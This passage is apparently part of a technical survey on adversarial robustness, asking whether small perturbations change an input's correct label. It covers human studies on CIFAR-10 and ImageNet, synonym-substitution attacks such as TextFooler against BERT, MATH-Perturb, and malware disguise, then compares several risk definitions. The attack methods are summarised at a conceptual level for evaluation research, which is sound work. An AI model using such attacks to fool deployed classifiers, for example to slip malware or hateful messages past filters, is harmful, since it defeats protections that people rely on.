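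For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite several signs that perturbations may change the correct label, all at limits above the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reported in 2018 that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Another group used changes of 16/255 to make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Some defences aimed to withstand changes of 32/255, which Tsipras and colleagues found large enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another.

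### CIFAR-10 at the standard limit

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 8/255 limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They wanted to know how much higher that figure could go with larger networks and more data.

They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

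$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E=0.48$. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with the fitted line $1.2575-0.7496L$, which gives a plateau of about 90%. Another of their formulas has $E=0.52$, which would put the plateau nearer 87%. Both are long extrapolations from networks that reached about 74%.

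To find out why accuracy might level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions at their own pace over several days, rating their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues did not show the three people the other 7,371 images, but assumed they would have labeled all of them correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

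The remaining 9.5% does not directly measure how many labels the attack changed. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so people also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. The images include 632 that the network had misclassified before any attack, and some of these may be hard for people too. The attack accounts for only about six of the 9.5 percentage points.

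A second count looks at individual images. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid, and described 39% of these as "deceptive", meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, which they called ambiguous, no object was clear. The 10,000 test images then divide as follows:

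| Result under attack | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network still gives the original label; not shown to people | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network is wrong; image still fits its original label | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network is wrong; image is ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network and most people give the same new answer | about 284 | 2.8% |

The deceptive images are the most likely to have been wrongly counted as errors. One originally showed a horse, but people no longer recognized a horse in it after the attack. The ambiguous images may have no correct label. The failures on the 1,902 valid images, by far the largest group, appear to be real errors.

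The study included only images on which the network's answer differed from the original label, so it could not detect cases where the attack changed the correct label but the network still gave the original one. The attack was also designed to fool a network, and one designed to change what people see might succeed on many more images, as hand editing did on MNIST. The three raters were a small sample from the same team, and they knew that the images had been attacked.

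The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for a dog after the weaker attack used in adversarial training. Training would still teach the network to label the image "horse".

### How high can a benchmark score go?

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% ($7{,}371/9{,}273$). Estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is still much less accurate than people, so changed labels explain only part of its shortfall.

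On this set of attacked images, a classifier that always agreed with the human majority would be marked wrong on the 2.8% that are deceptive and could only guess on the 4.4% that are ambiguous, so it would score between about 93% and 97%. It could score lower if AutoAttack targeted it directly, because the attack would search for images near the boundaries of human judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise caution that their figures for humans do not measure how well people would do against an attack that targeted them.

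They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. But Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a classifier to score 100%. The two findings are compatible if the limit on robustness applies only to classifiers that agree with people. A classifier can exceed that limit by giving the original label even when the changed image shows something else, as the certified MNIST network did.

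Changed labels also make small differences between leading networks hard to interpret. If perturbations can change the correct label of at least 2.8% of images, a lead of 5.6 percentage points or less in robust accuracy does not guarantee a lower error-region risk. The top seven CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench are within five points of each other, so their robust accuracies are not enough to establish their ranking by error-region risk, although the current order may still be right.

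### New labels, unclear images and hurried mistakes

When a person labels an altered 3 as a 5, the image may now show a 5, in which case a classifier that answers 5 should not be counted as wrong. But the person may also be guessing because the image is too unclear to have a correct label, or misreading an image that still clearly shows a 3. In the last case, the correct label is still 3, so a classifier that answers 5 is wrong.

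Bartoldson and colleagues describe 2018 work by Elsayed and colleagues, in which attacks on networks without robust training misled people only when they had little time to answer. These hurried mistakes do not show that the images' correct labels had changed.

Images altered to attack robust networks affect people more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of animals. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. In one experiment they pushed images away from their original category in any direction, and in another they pushed them towards a chosen category.

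With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 30, about 90% of answers in the first experiment differed from the original category. This figure alone does not show that the images had acquired new labels, because the test had no "cannot tell" option and random guesses among nine categories would differ from the original 89% of the time.

The second experiment is stronger evidence. People chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same limit, had no such effect, and neither did perturbations made with an ordinary network. In follow-up tests, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the 60% is a share of answers, so it doesn't measure how many images most people relabelled.

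The limit of 30 is also much larger than the limits used in benchmarks. The images have 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6. Gaziv and colleagues had trained their most effective network against perturbations of up to 3, a tenth of the limit they then allowed. People chose the intended category more than 10% of the time only at distances above about 9. The results show that fairly small changes can make people assign a photograph to a new category, but they do not show that changes within the usual ImageNet limit can do this.

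### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies differ in the kinds of images they used or the questions people answered, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the rates that Tramèr et al. and Bartoldson et al. measured.

The closest evidence at 8/255 comes from two images shown at a lecture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports attacks that made a network label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same new labels as the network. Fort argues that such attacks should perhaps not count as successful. But he was defending a method he had helped design, and two images are too few to estimate how often attacks change the label people choose.

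*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed, with limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Detection rates do not measure label changes, because someone can notice that an image has been altered and still see the same object in it.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds no consistent size at which an ℓ2 perturbation makes a CIFAR-10 image ambiguous. In its examples, a ship could be mistaken for a car after a change of 1.12, while a horse is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2. These are the researchers' own impressions. Both changes are more than twice the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

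*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies large perturbations that leave a network's answer unchanged. At an ℓ2 distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave the original label every time, while a separately trained network did so for only 48.5% of the images. In a pilot study, five people also recognized fewer images than the attacked network did. A distance of 16 is about nine times the largest that the 8/255 limit allows, and many of the images turn into coloured noise that fits neither the original label nor any other.

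Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust networks are poor substitutes for people in relabelling images, though using them would take much less effort. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the classifiers' labels. Because these were new images rather than small perturbations of photographs, the experiment does not measure how often benchmark limits change the correct label.

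On images built to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because one of the two disagreeing classifiers always matches the person's choice. None of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others, even though the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

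Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to create the images. The classifiers matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

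## What happens when the inputs are text or programs?

An adversary can shift every pixel of a photograph slightly without changing what people see. Text has no such invisible changes, and a single word can change the correct label. Adding "not" to "the film is good" reverses the review. The same problem arises for classifiers that judge the logical relation between two sentences. "Ann owns a dog" implies "Ann owns an animal" but contradicts "Ann owns no animal". Limiting the number of changed words therefore does little to preserve labels.

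Designers of text attacks try to preserve the meaning as well. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that matter most to a classifier's output and replaces them with apparent synonyms until the output changes. To find these synonyms, it represents each word as a list of numbers and looks for words with similar lists. Jin and colleagues report that the altered texts keep their meaning and that people still give them the same labels. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that people still classified the altered texts correctly.

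### Two altered film reviews

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review that the TextFooler attack altered. The attack changed three words, turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative.

If people read the new sentence as negative, then $h(x)=c(x)=\text{positive}$ and $h(x')=c(x')=\text{negative}$. The classifier is right both times, but its second prediction is an error under the prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions. If people find the new sentence meaningless, it has no correct label to compare with the classifier's output.

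In another example, an attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead. The model's output changed from negative to positive, although the review is still negative.

| Definition | "Riveting" review, output now negative | "Skip the film" review, output now positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
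| Corrupted input | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Error region | attack fails | attack succeeds |

Reported success rates for text attacks combine both kinds of case.

### What happened when people checked the attacks

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues to alter reviews from standard collections. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70.

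A stricter version of TextFooler accepted a replacement only if both the word and the whole sentence scored as very similar to the original and a grammar checker found no new errors. The average ratings on three collections of reviews rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. Across five data sets, the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The similarity limits caused most of the fall, since dropping the grammar check raised success by only about one percentage point.

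Some of the lost attacks were valid, because strict limits exclude some harmless replacements along with the bad ones. Even a replacement that preserves the meaning can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to distinguish modern from early modern English.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked altered texts in order to build a benchmark. They attacked three networks on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and filtered the results in stages:

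1. Keep an altered text only if it fools all three networks.
2. Discard it if the attack replaced more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, use a similarity score instead.
3. Ask five people to label it, and keep it only if at least four of them agree on the original label.

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people. Their detailed counts do not support a figure that high, because the first two steps removed most of the examples before anyone read them. On every task, though, the people in step 3 rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw, and on two tasks they rejected about 70%. The last column is an estimate of how many unaltered texts would fail the same test, based on the raters' individual accuracy and assuming they make mistakes independently.

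| Task | Fewer than four people agreed | At least four agreed on a new label | Estimated failures on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| Logical relation between sentences (MNLI) | 45% | 26% | 25% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 32% | 26% | 15% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 52% | 18% | 15% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 37% | 31% | 14% |

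These shares may not hold for all generated examples. If an edit changes the correct label, three accurate networks will tend to change their predictions to match, so step 1 may favour false alarms. The shares also depend on the kind of edit. On film reviews, people rejected about 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw, but only 22% of those from an attack that introduces typing errors.

At least one apparent false alarm remains in the benchmark. The original questions were about learning mixed martial arts at age 26 and at age 24, so the correct label was "not equivalent". The attack changed the age in the first question to 24, but the benchmark still lists "not equivalent" as correct and "equivalent" as the classifier's error.

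Many of the remaining examples cause real errors. ELECTRA, a network that was not used in the filtering, averaged 93.2 on the original tasks and 41.7 on the new benchmark, which also includes difficult examples written by people.

### Lost meaning and changed labels

Later audits disagree about how bad the attacks are, partly because they measure different things. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues combined human ratings of individual word replacements with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

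Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give altered texts their original label. They used nine attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews, and each of 378 participants labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative. The participants' answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. For texts altered by TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for unaltered texts, so a text can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative.

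Every altered text in this study had changed the classifier's output. Since there were only two labels, anyone who rejected the original label chose the classifier's new, supposedly wrong one. This happened in 28% of cases overall and in 45% for each of the two worst attacks. The question had no "cannot tell" option, so some of these people were probably guessing, and the figures don't show how many texts had a new correct label.

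The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, but it did affect how clear and natural the texts seemed. Limiting the number of changed words would therefore have made these attacks less noticeable without making the original labels more reliable.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) traced the problem to the replacement words. One attack takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, without checking which sense of a word the sentence uses. It might replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" with "urge". Of the 26,600 replacements it made, only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms of some other sense.

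Automatic similarity checks did not reliably catch the bad replacements. Chiang and Lee found that a widely used sentence-similarity score fell by about the same amount whether they replaced words with synonyms or with opposites. Similarity scores for individual words separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but were poor at detecting synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

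Some researchers now check validity as part of the experiment. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which people and language models rewrote statements that a classifier labels as truthful or deceptive. A separate group of 349 people judged whether each version fitted a summary of the original. The researchers then dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites and none of the models' rewrites. *LBA* (2026) uses the language model GPT-4o instead of people to detect changes of meaning. This is cheaper, but GPT-4o can misread an altered text too, and it mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered film reviews.

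### Questions whose correct answer changes

The audits looked for labels that had changed by accident, but other researchers change the correct answer on purpose to test whether a language model's answer changes accordingly. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students made two edited versions of each, changing as little text as possible. The "simple" version can be solved by the original method, while the "hard" version needs a different one. Both have a new correct answer, which a second annotator checked.

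In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

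That is a missed error. A test that kept the original answer would count 1/12 as robust and the correct answer, 1/36, as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues score models against the new answers, but they also report how many wrong answers matched the old ones, so both scores can be worked out for the hard problems:

| Model's answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1-mini | Scored against the old answer | Scored against the new answer |
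|---|---|---|---|---|
| New correct answer | 218 | 219 | error (false alarm) | correct |
| Old answer | 10 | 9 | robust (missed error) | error |
| Any other answer | 51 | 51 | error | error |
| **Score** | | | 3.6% and 3.2% | 78.1% and 78.5% |

A model that memorized the original answers and ignored every edit would score 100% against the old answers and 0% against the new ones. It would be the text counterpart of the robust networks that still classified an altered 3 as a 3.

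For 15 of the 18 models tested, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard problems repeated the old answer. A changed answer alone did not cause many errors for o1-mini, which solved 95% of the simple versions and never repeated an old answer in its 14 errors there. Scores were lower on the hard versions partly because those problems are more difficult.

Models can keep using an old method without repeating the old answer. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorized techniques that no longer applied. When they gave o1-mini the original problem and its solution as an example, it solved 24 hard problems that it had failed without the example, but failed 24 that it had solved.

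All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a later, related test that combines text with images and changes key conditions in simple problems. It reports that models recited solutions instead of reasoning.

A test can still keep the original answer as the correct one when an edit should not change it. For example, GSM-IC, a 2023 test, adds irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems.

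### Programs that must keep their function

Someone who disguises a malicious program wants it to do the same harm as before. If it does, it is still malware, and the original label is still correct. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) define an attack so that the disguised program must still do the same harm.

They distinguish an object $z$, such as a phone app, from its features $\varphi(z)$, the list of numbers that the classifier uses. The attacker changes the object itself, through a sequence of transformations $T$ that produces $z'=T(z)$. A full description of the attack specifies four constraints:

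- **Available transformations:** which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** which behaviour must stay the same.
- **Plausibility:** what the object must look like to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which clean-up steps the changes must survive, such as the removal of unused code.

The second constraint is the one that can preserve the label. Pierazzi and colleagues define it through a set of tests $\Upsilon$. The two objects count as equivalent if

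$$\tau(z,z')=1\quad\text{for every test }\tau\in\Upsilon,$$

where 1 means that the pair passes. A typical test runs both programs on the same input and checks that they produce the same output.

If the tests ensure that the harmful function survives, then $c(z')=c(z)=\text{malicious}$ however much code the attacker has added, so the corrupted-input and error-region definitions agree. The attacker's purpose guarantees that the label stays the same here, so the perturbation does not have to be small.

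Tests cannot guarantee that a modified program always behaves like the original, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that one earlier attack on Android malware may have significantly altered what the programs did, and many of the modified apps failed to work. If the changes destroyed a program's harmful function, "benign" may be the correct label, and it would then be wrong to count that label as a misclassification.

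The argument also works in only one direction. Malware is still malicious after harmless code is added to it, but adding malicious code to a harmless app turns the app into malware. A test that kept the app's original label, "benign", would count a classifier as correct for missing the malware.

This protection does not apply to attacks that change only the features. A changed list of features may not correspond to any working program, or may correspond to several that behave differently, so its correct label may be undefined.

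Spam, phishing and hate speech resemble malware in this respect. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a disguised hateful message has failed if readers no longer find it hateful. A filter for such messages, like the classifier in the bonus example, aims to recover the original label. That label is usually still correct because the sender wants the message to keep its effect. But testers cannot run a message as they would a program, so they have to ask readers whether it still has its intended effect.

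## Which definitions have been proposed instead, and what do they cost?

Malware is usually still malware after it is disguised, but most perturbations are not guaranteed to preserve an input's correct label. Some researchers have therefore changed the definition of a successful attack, most directly by using error-region risk.

### Using the perturbed input's own label

Gourdeau compares the two risks on four points:

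| | Corrupted-input risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ground truth's own risk always zero? | no | yes |
| Does the ground truth always have the lowest risk? | no | yes |
| Is a labelled sample enough to estimate the risk? | yes | no |
| Which classifier has the lowest risk if the adversary can reach every input? | a constant function | the ground truth |

The last row is an advantage of error-region risk, but it also points to a weakness. If the adversary can reach every input, a single misclassified input lets it succeed from every original. Every imperfect classifier then has a risk of 1, whether it is wrong on one input or on all of them, so the measure can't be used to compare them.

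The third row gives the main practical difficulty, which is that a tester needs correct labels for inputs that appear in no data set. Theorists can avoid this problem by proving that an algorithm has low risk instead of measuring it, as Gourdeau does for FIND-S.

Error-region risk is also undefined where an input has no correct label, so testers need a rule for ambiguous images. They could bar the adversary from using them, or count every answer except "I do not know" as an error. The choice matters on CIFAR-10, where about 4.4% of the test images became ambiguous when Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the leading network.

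Another objection to error-region risk is that it counts mistakes that have nothing to do with disguise. Suppose an adversary draws on a 3 until everybody reads it as an 8, and the classifier outputs 6. The answer is wrong, but the classifier would have made the same mistake if someone had written that 8 from scratch. People can see that the digit has changed, so the adversary has not hidden anything.

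### Requiring the label to stay the same

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* defines a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, $c(x')=c(x)$, and the classifier gets it wrong, $h(x')\neq c(x')$. Suggala and colleagues had earlier used a similar restriction to remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

A slightly looser rule requires the output to differ from the correct labels of both the original and the changed input, so that $h(x')\neq c(x)$ and $h(x')\neq c(x')$. With only two possible labels, the rules are equivalent, because the output can differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ only if they are equal. But with ten digits, if a 3 becomes an 8 and the classifier outputs 6, only the looser rule counts an error.

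Neither rule produces false alarms, but both miss some errors. Under either rule, a network that labels every altered 3 as a 3 is counted as making no errors, even if some of those images now show a 5. Testers also still need to know $c(x')$, so these rules do not save any labelling.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, set four definitions side by side for problems with two labels:

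| Their name | The adversary succeeds if some allowed $x'$ has | Can training data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| True label loss (error region) | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | no |
| Stability loss (corrupted input) | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | yes |
| Constrained adversary loss | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ and $c(x')=c(x)$ | no |
| Incentive-aware adversary loss | $h(x')\neq c(x)$, where only originals with label 0 can change | yes |

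The incentive-aware loss assumes that label 1 is the favourable outcome, such as an approved loan. An applicant who already deserves approval has no reason to alter anything, so the classifier only has to classify that applicant's unaltered input correctly.

A classifier that withstands every attack at $x$ under the stability loss also withstands every attack there under the constrained and incentive-aware losses. Withstanding every attack at $x$ under the true label loss guarantees this only for the constrained loss.

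The choice of loss also affects what a learner can guarantee about a single prediction. Balcan and colleagues study learners that output, with each prediction, how far the adversary may have moved the input without making the prediction wrong. For example, suppose the ground truth is known to be a threshold on a line, the training data have label 0 at −0.02 and label 1 at 0.03, and the test input is 0.08. Every threshold that fits the data gives 0.08 the label 1, so predicting 1 is correct under the true label loss however far the adversary moved the input. Under the stability loss, 1 is guaranteed to be correct only if the adversary moved the input by less than 0.05, because an original input below 0.03 might have had label 0.

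The paper proves a similar difference for linear classifiers when the data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard Gaussian. Suppose the adversary moves inputs by up to 0.05, and each answer must come with a guarantee against moves of the same size. With unlimited data, the learner can give that guarantee for at least 90% of original inputs under the true label loss, 80% under the stability loss and 90% under the incentive-aware loss. These guarantees require the ground truth to belong to the class that the learner considers. The paper leaves open how to compute them efficiently for neural networks.

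### Radii that shrink near a class boundary

Another way to avoid label changes is to give each original its own perturbation set. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) take this approach in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They show that if the share of data within distance $r$ of the best classifier's boundary is at most $\varepsilon$, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-input risk has a standard risk within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. In the threshold example with originals spread evenly from −1 to 1, that share equals $r$, so a radius of 0.01 lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. For some distributions, though, a slightly larger radius makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half the data.

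A single small radius is not ideal either. In one of their examples, the data consist of four equally likely points in the plane, $(-1,0.9)$ and $(1,0.9)$ with label 0 and $(-1,1.1)$ and $(1,2)$ with label 1. The left-hand pair limits a common radius to 0.1, although a boundary could stay 0.55 away from both right-hand points.

Chowdhury and Urner therefore define an adaptive loss whose radius varies with the input. A classifier fails at $x$ if it mislabels $x$, or if its label changes anywhere in the largest ball around $x$ on which the best classifier's label is constant. The best classifier's adaptive loss then equals its standard risk. The best classifier is unknown, so they substitute a radius of $c$ times the distance to the nearest training input with a different label, where $c$ is now a constant. If $c\leq1/2$, balls around training inputs with different labels cannot overlap.

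This substitute can still allow label changes. The two closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so $c=1/2$ gives every training digit a radius of at least 0.368. Tramèr and colleagues had already altered some digits within a smaller radius, 0.3, so that people labelled them differently.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines the region around $x$ as every point that is closer to $x$ than to any possible original with a different best label. These regions need not be balls. The paper extends the best classifier to inputs that never occur naturally by giving each one the label of the nearest input that does. Requiring this classifier to give one answer throughout each region does not reduce its accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around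 every original.

The threshold example shows how differently these definitions treat a small mistake. The correct label changes at 0, the classifier's threshold is $t$, and the first four rows use a radius of 0.1:

| Definition | $t=0$ | $t=0.01$ | $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error region | 0 | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Label must stay the same | 0 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
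| Incentive-aware | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chowdhury and Urner, exact version | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the classifier fails Chowdhury and Urner's exact test on every original with label 1. For example, the ball around 0.6 reaches down to 0, and the classifier mislabels points just above 0. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions reach only halfway to 0, so the classifier fails only on originals between 0 and 0.02, which are 1% of the data.

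Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri allow noisy labels, but learning to be robust on such large regions takes more evidence. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier labels each input by a majority vote of its $k$ closest training examples. To reach the best possible accuracy, $k$ only has to grow without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of the data. To be robust on these regions as well, $k$ has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. The faster growth is needed because a chance cluster of wrong labels hardly affects average accuracy, but an adversary can move inputs to where it causes errors.

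Their extension of the ground truth may also assign different labels than people would. For example, if a faded 3 with a faint 5 drawn over it is closer to the original 3 than to any real 5, its label remains 3 even when people see a 5.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* makes the limit depend on direction as well. For each original $x$, it draws lines to training images $\tilde x$ of other classes. The "threat" of a perturbation $\delta$ is

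$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}.$$

A threat of 1 means the perturbation goes halfway towards an image of another class. On ImageNet, with 50 reference images for each of the other 999 classes, computing the threat takes 49,950 comparisons per image.

The researchers tested the measure with 150 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog at various strengths. An ℓ∞ limit low enough to exclude replacing one image with another also excluded many harmless corruptions. The new measure gave low scores to most of the corruptions and high scores to the replacements. But the label-changing perturbations in this test turned one real photograph completely into another, and partial changes are harder to exclude. Moving 40% of the way to the nearest reference image of another class gives a threat of 0.8, which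 a limit of 1 allows. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 moved digits by a similar amount and changed the label of many of them.

### Changing what the network learns

Pang and colleagues' objection to the usual training objective applies even when the most likely label stays the same. Suppose people would call an image a 3 with probability 0.95, and a smudged version a 3 with probability 0.7. The usual objective pushes the network to output 0.95 for the smudged version too.

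Let $p(\cdot\mid x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels at $x$ and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ the network's. The usual objective and their "self-consistent" alternative are

$$R_{\mathrm{usual}}=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),\qquad R_{\mathrm{SC}}=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

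where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere minimizes the second objective.

Nobody knows how the true probabilities change from one image to the next, and the researchers' attempts to estimate this gave unreliable results. They looked for a bound instead. If a true distance $\mathcal D$ replaces KL, the triangle inequality gives

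$$|R^{\mathcal D}_{\mathrm{usual}}-C|\leq R^{\mathcal D}_{\mathrm{SC}}\leq R^{\mathcal D}_{\mathrm{usual}}+C,\qquad C=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_x\max_{x'}\mathcal D\big(p(\cdot\mid x),p(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

When labels are certain and $\mathcal D$ is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, $C$ is the probability that the adversary can change the correct label. The inequality then limits the gap between corrupted-input risk and error-region risk, as the earlier bound did.

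The left-hand inequality implies that once the usual error falls below $C$, training that reduces it further raises the minimum possible self-consistent error. In a one-dimensional experiment where $C$ was about 0.12, the self-consistent error began to rise when the usual error reached roughly that value.

For real images, Pang and colleagues replaced KL with squared error, which their bounds support. This changes ordinary adversarial training much less than the new definition suggests, because the network still learns the original label for every perturbed image and only the loss function differs. They also kept the usual robust accuracy for testing, assuming that the most likely label does not change.

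Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, change the labels. They argue that if perturbations lower the probability of the original label from 1 to 0.9, copying that label is equivalent to mislabelling at least 10% of the training set. They prove a lower bound on this noise that, for small perturbations, grows with the perturbation limit and the uncertainty of the original labels. If the original labels are certain, the bound is not positive, so it does not guarantee that there is any noise.

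Their method has three steps:

1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Soften or sharpen its output probabilities on each perturbed image, then mix them with the original label.
3. Train a second network on the mixture.

On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues gave the first network's adjusted output a weight of 0.8 and the original label the remaining 0.2. With those weights, if the first network gave an altered 3 a probability of 0.6 for 5 and 0.3 for 3, the second network's target would be 0.48 for 5 and 0.44 for 3. The target can therefore change when the correct label changes, but only if the first network detects the change, and that network was trained on the original labels. Dong and colleagues chose the weight by fitting the labels of perturbed validation images, and the fit is exact only if those labels are still correct after the perturbation.

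The method mainly reduces robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy fell from a best value of 47.35% to 41.42% by the end of ordinary adversarial training, but only from 49.05% to 48.80% with the mixed labels. Separately, Dong and colleagues used standard, non-adversarial training on images that had already been perturbed. Adversarial perturbations of 16/255 caused overfitting, but random noise of 80/255 did not. This fits the label-noise explanation but does not prove it, because adversarial perturbations also differ from random noise in other ways.

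A third approach keeps the original label but adjusts the perturbation limit for each training image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i),$$

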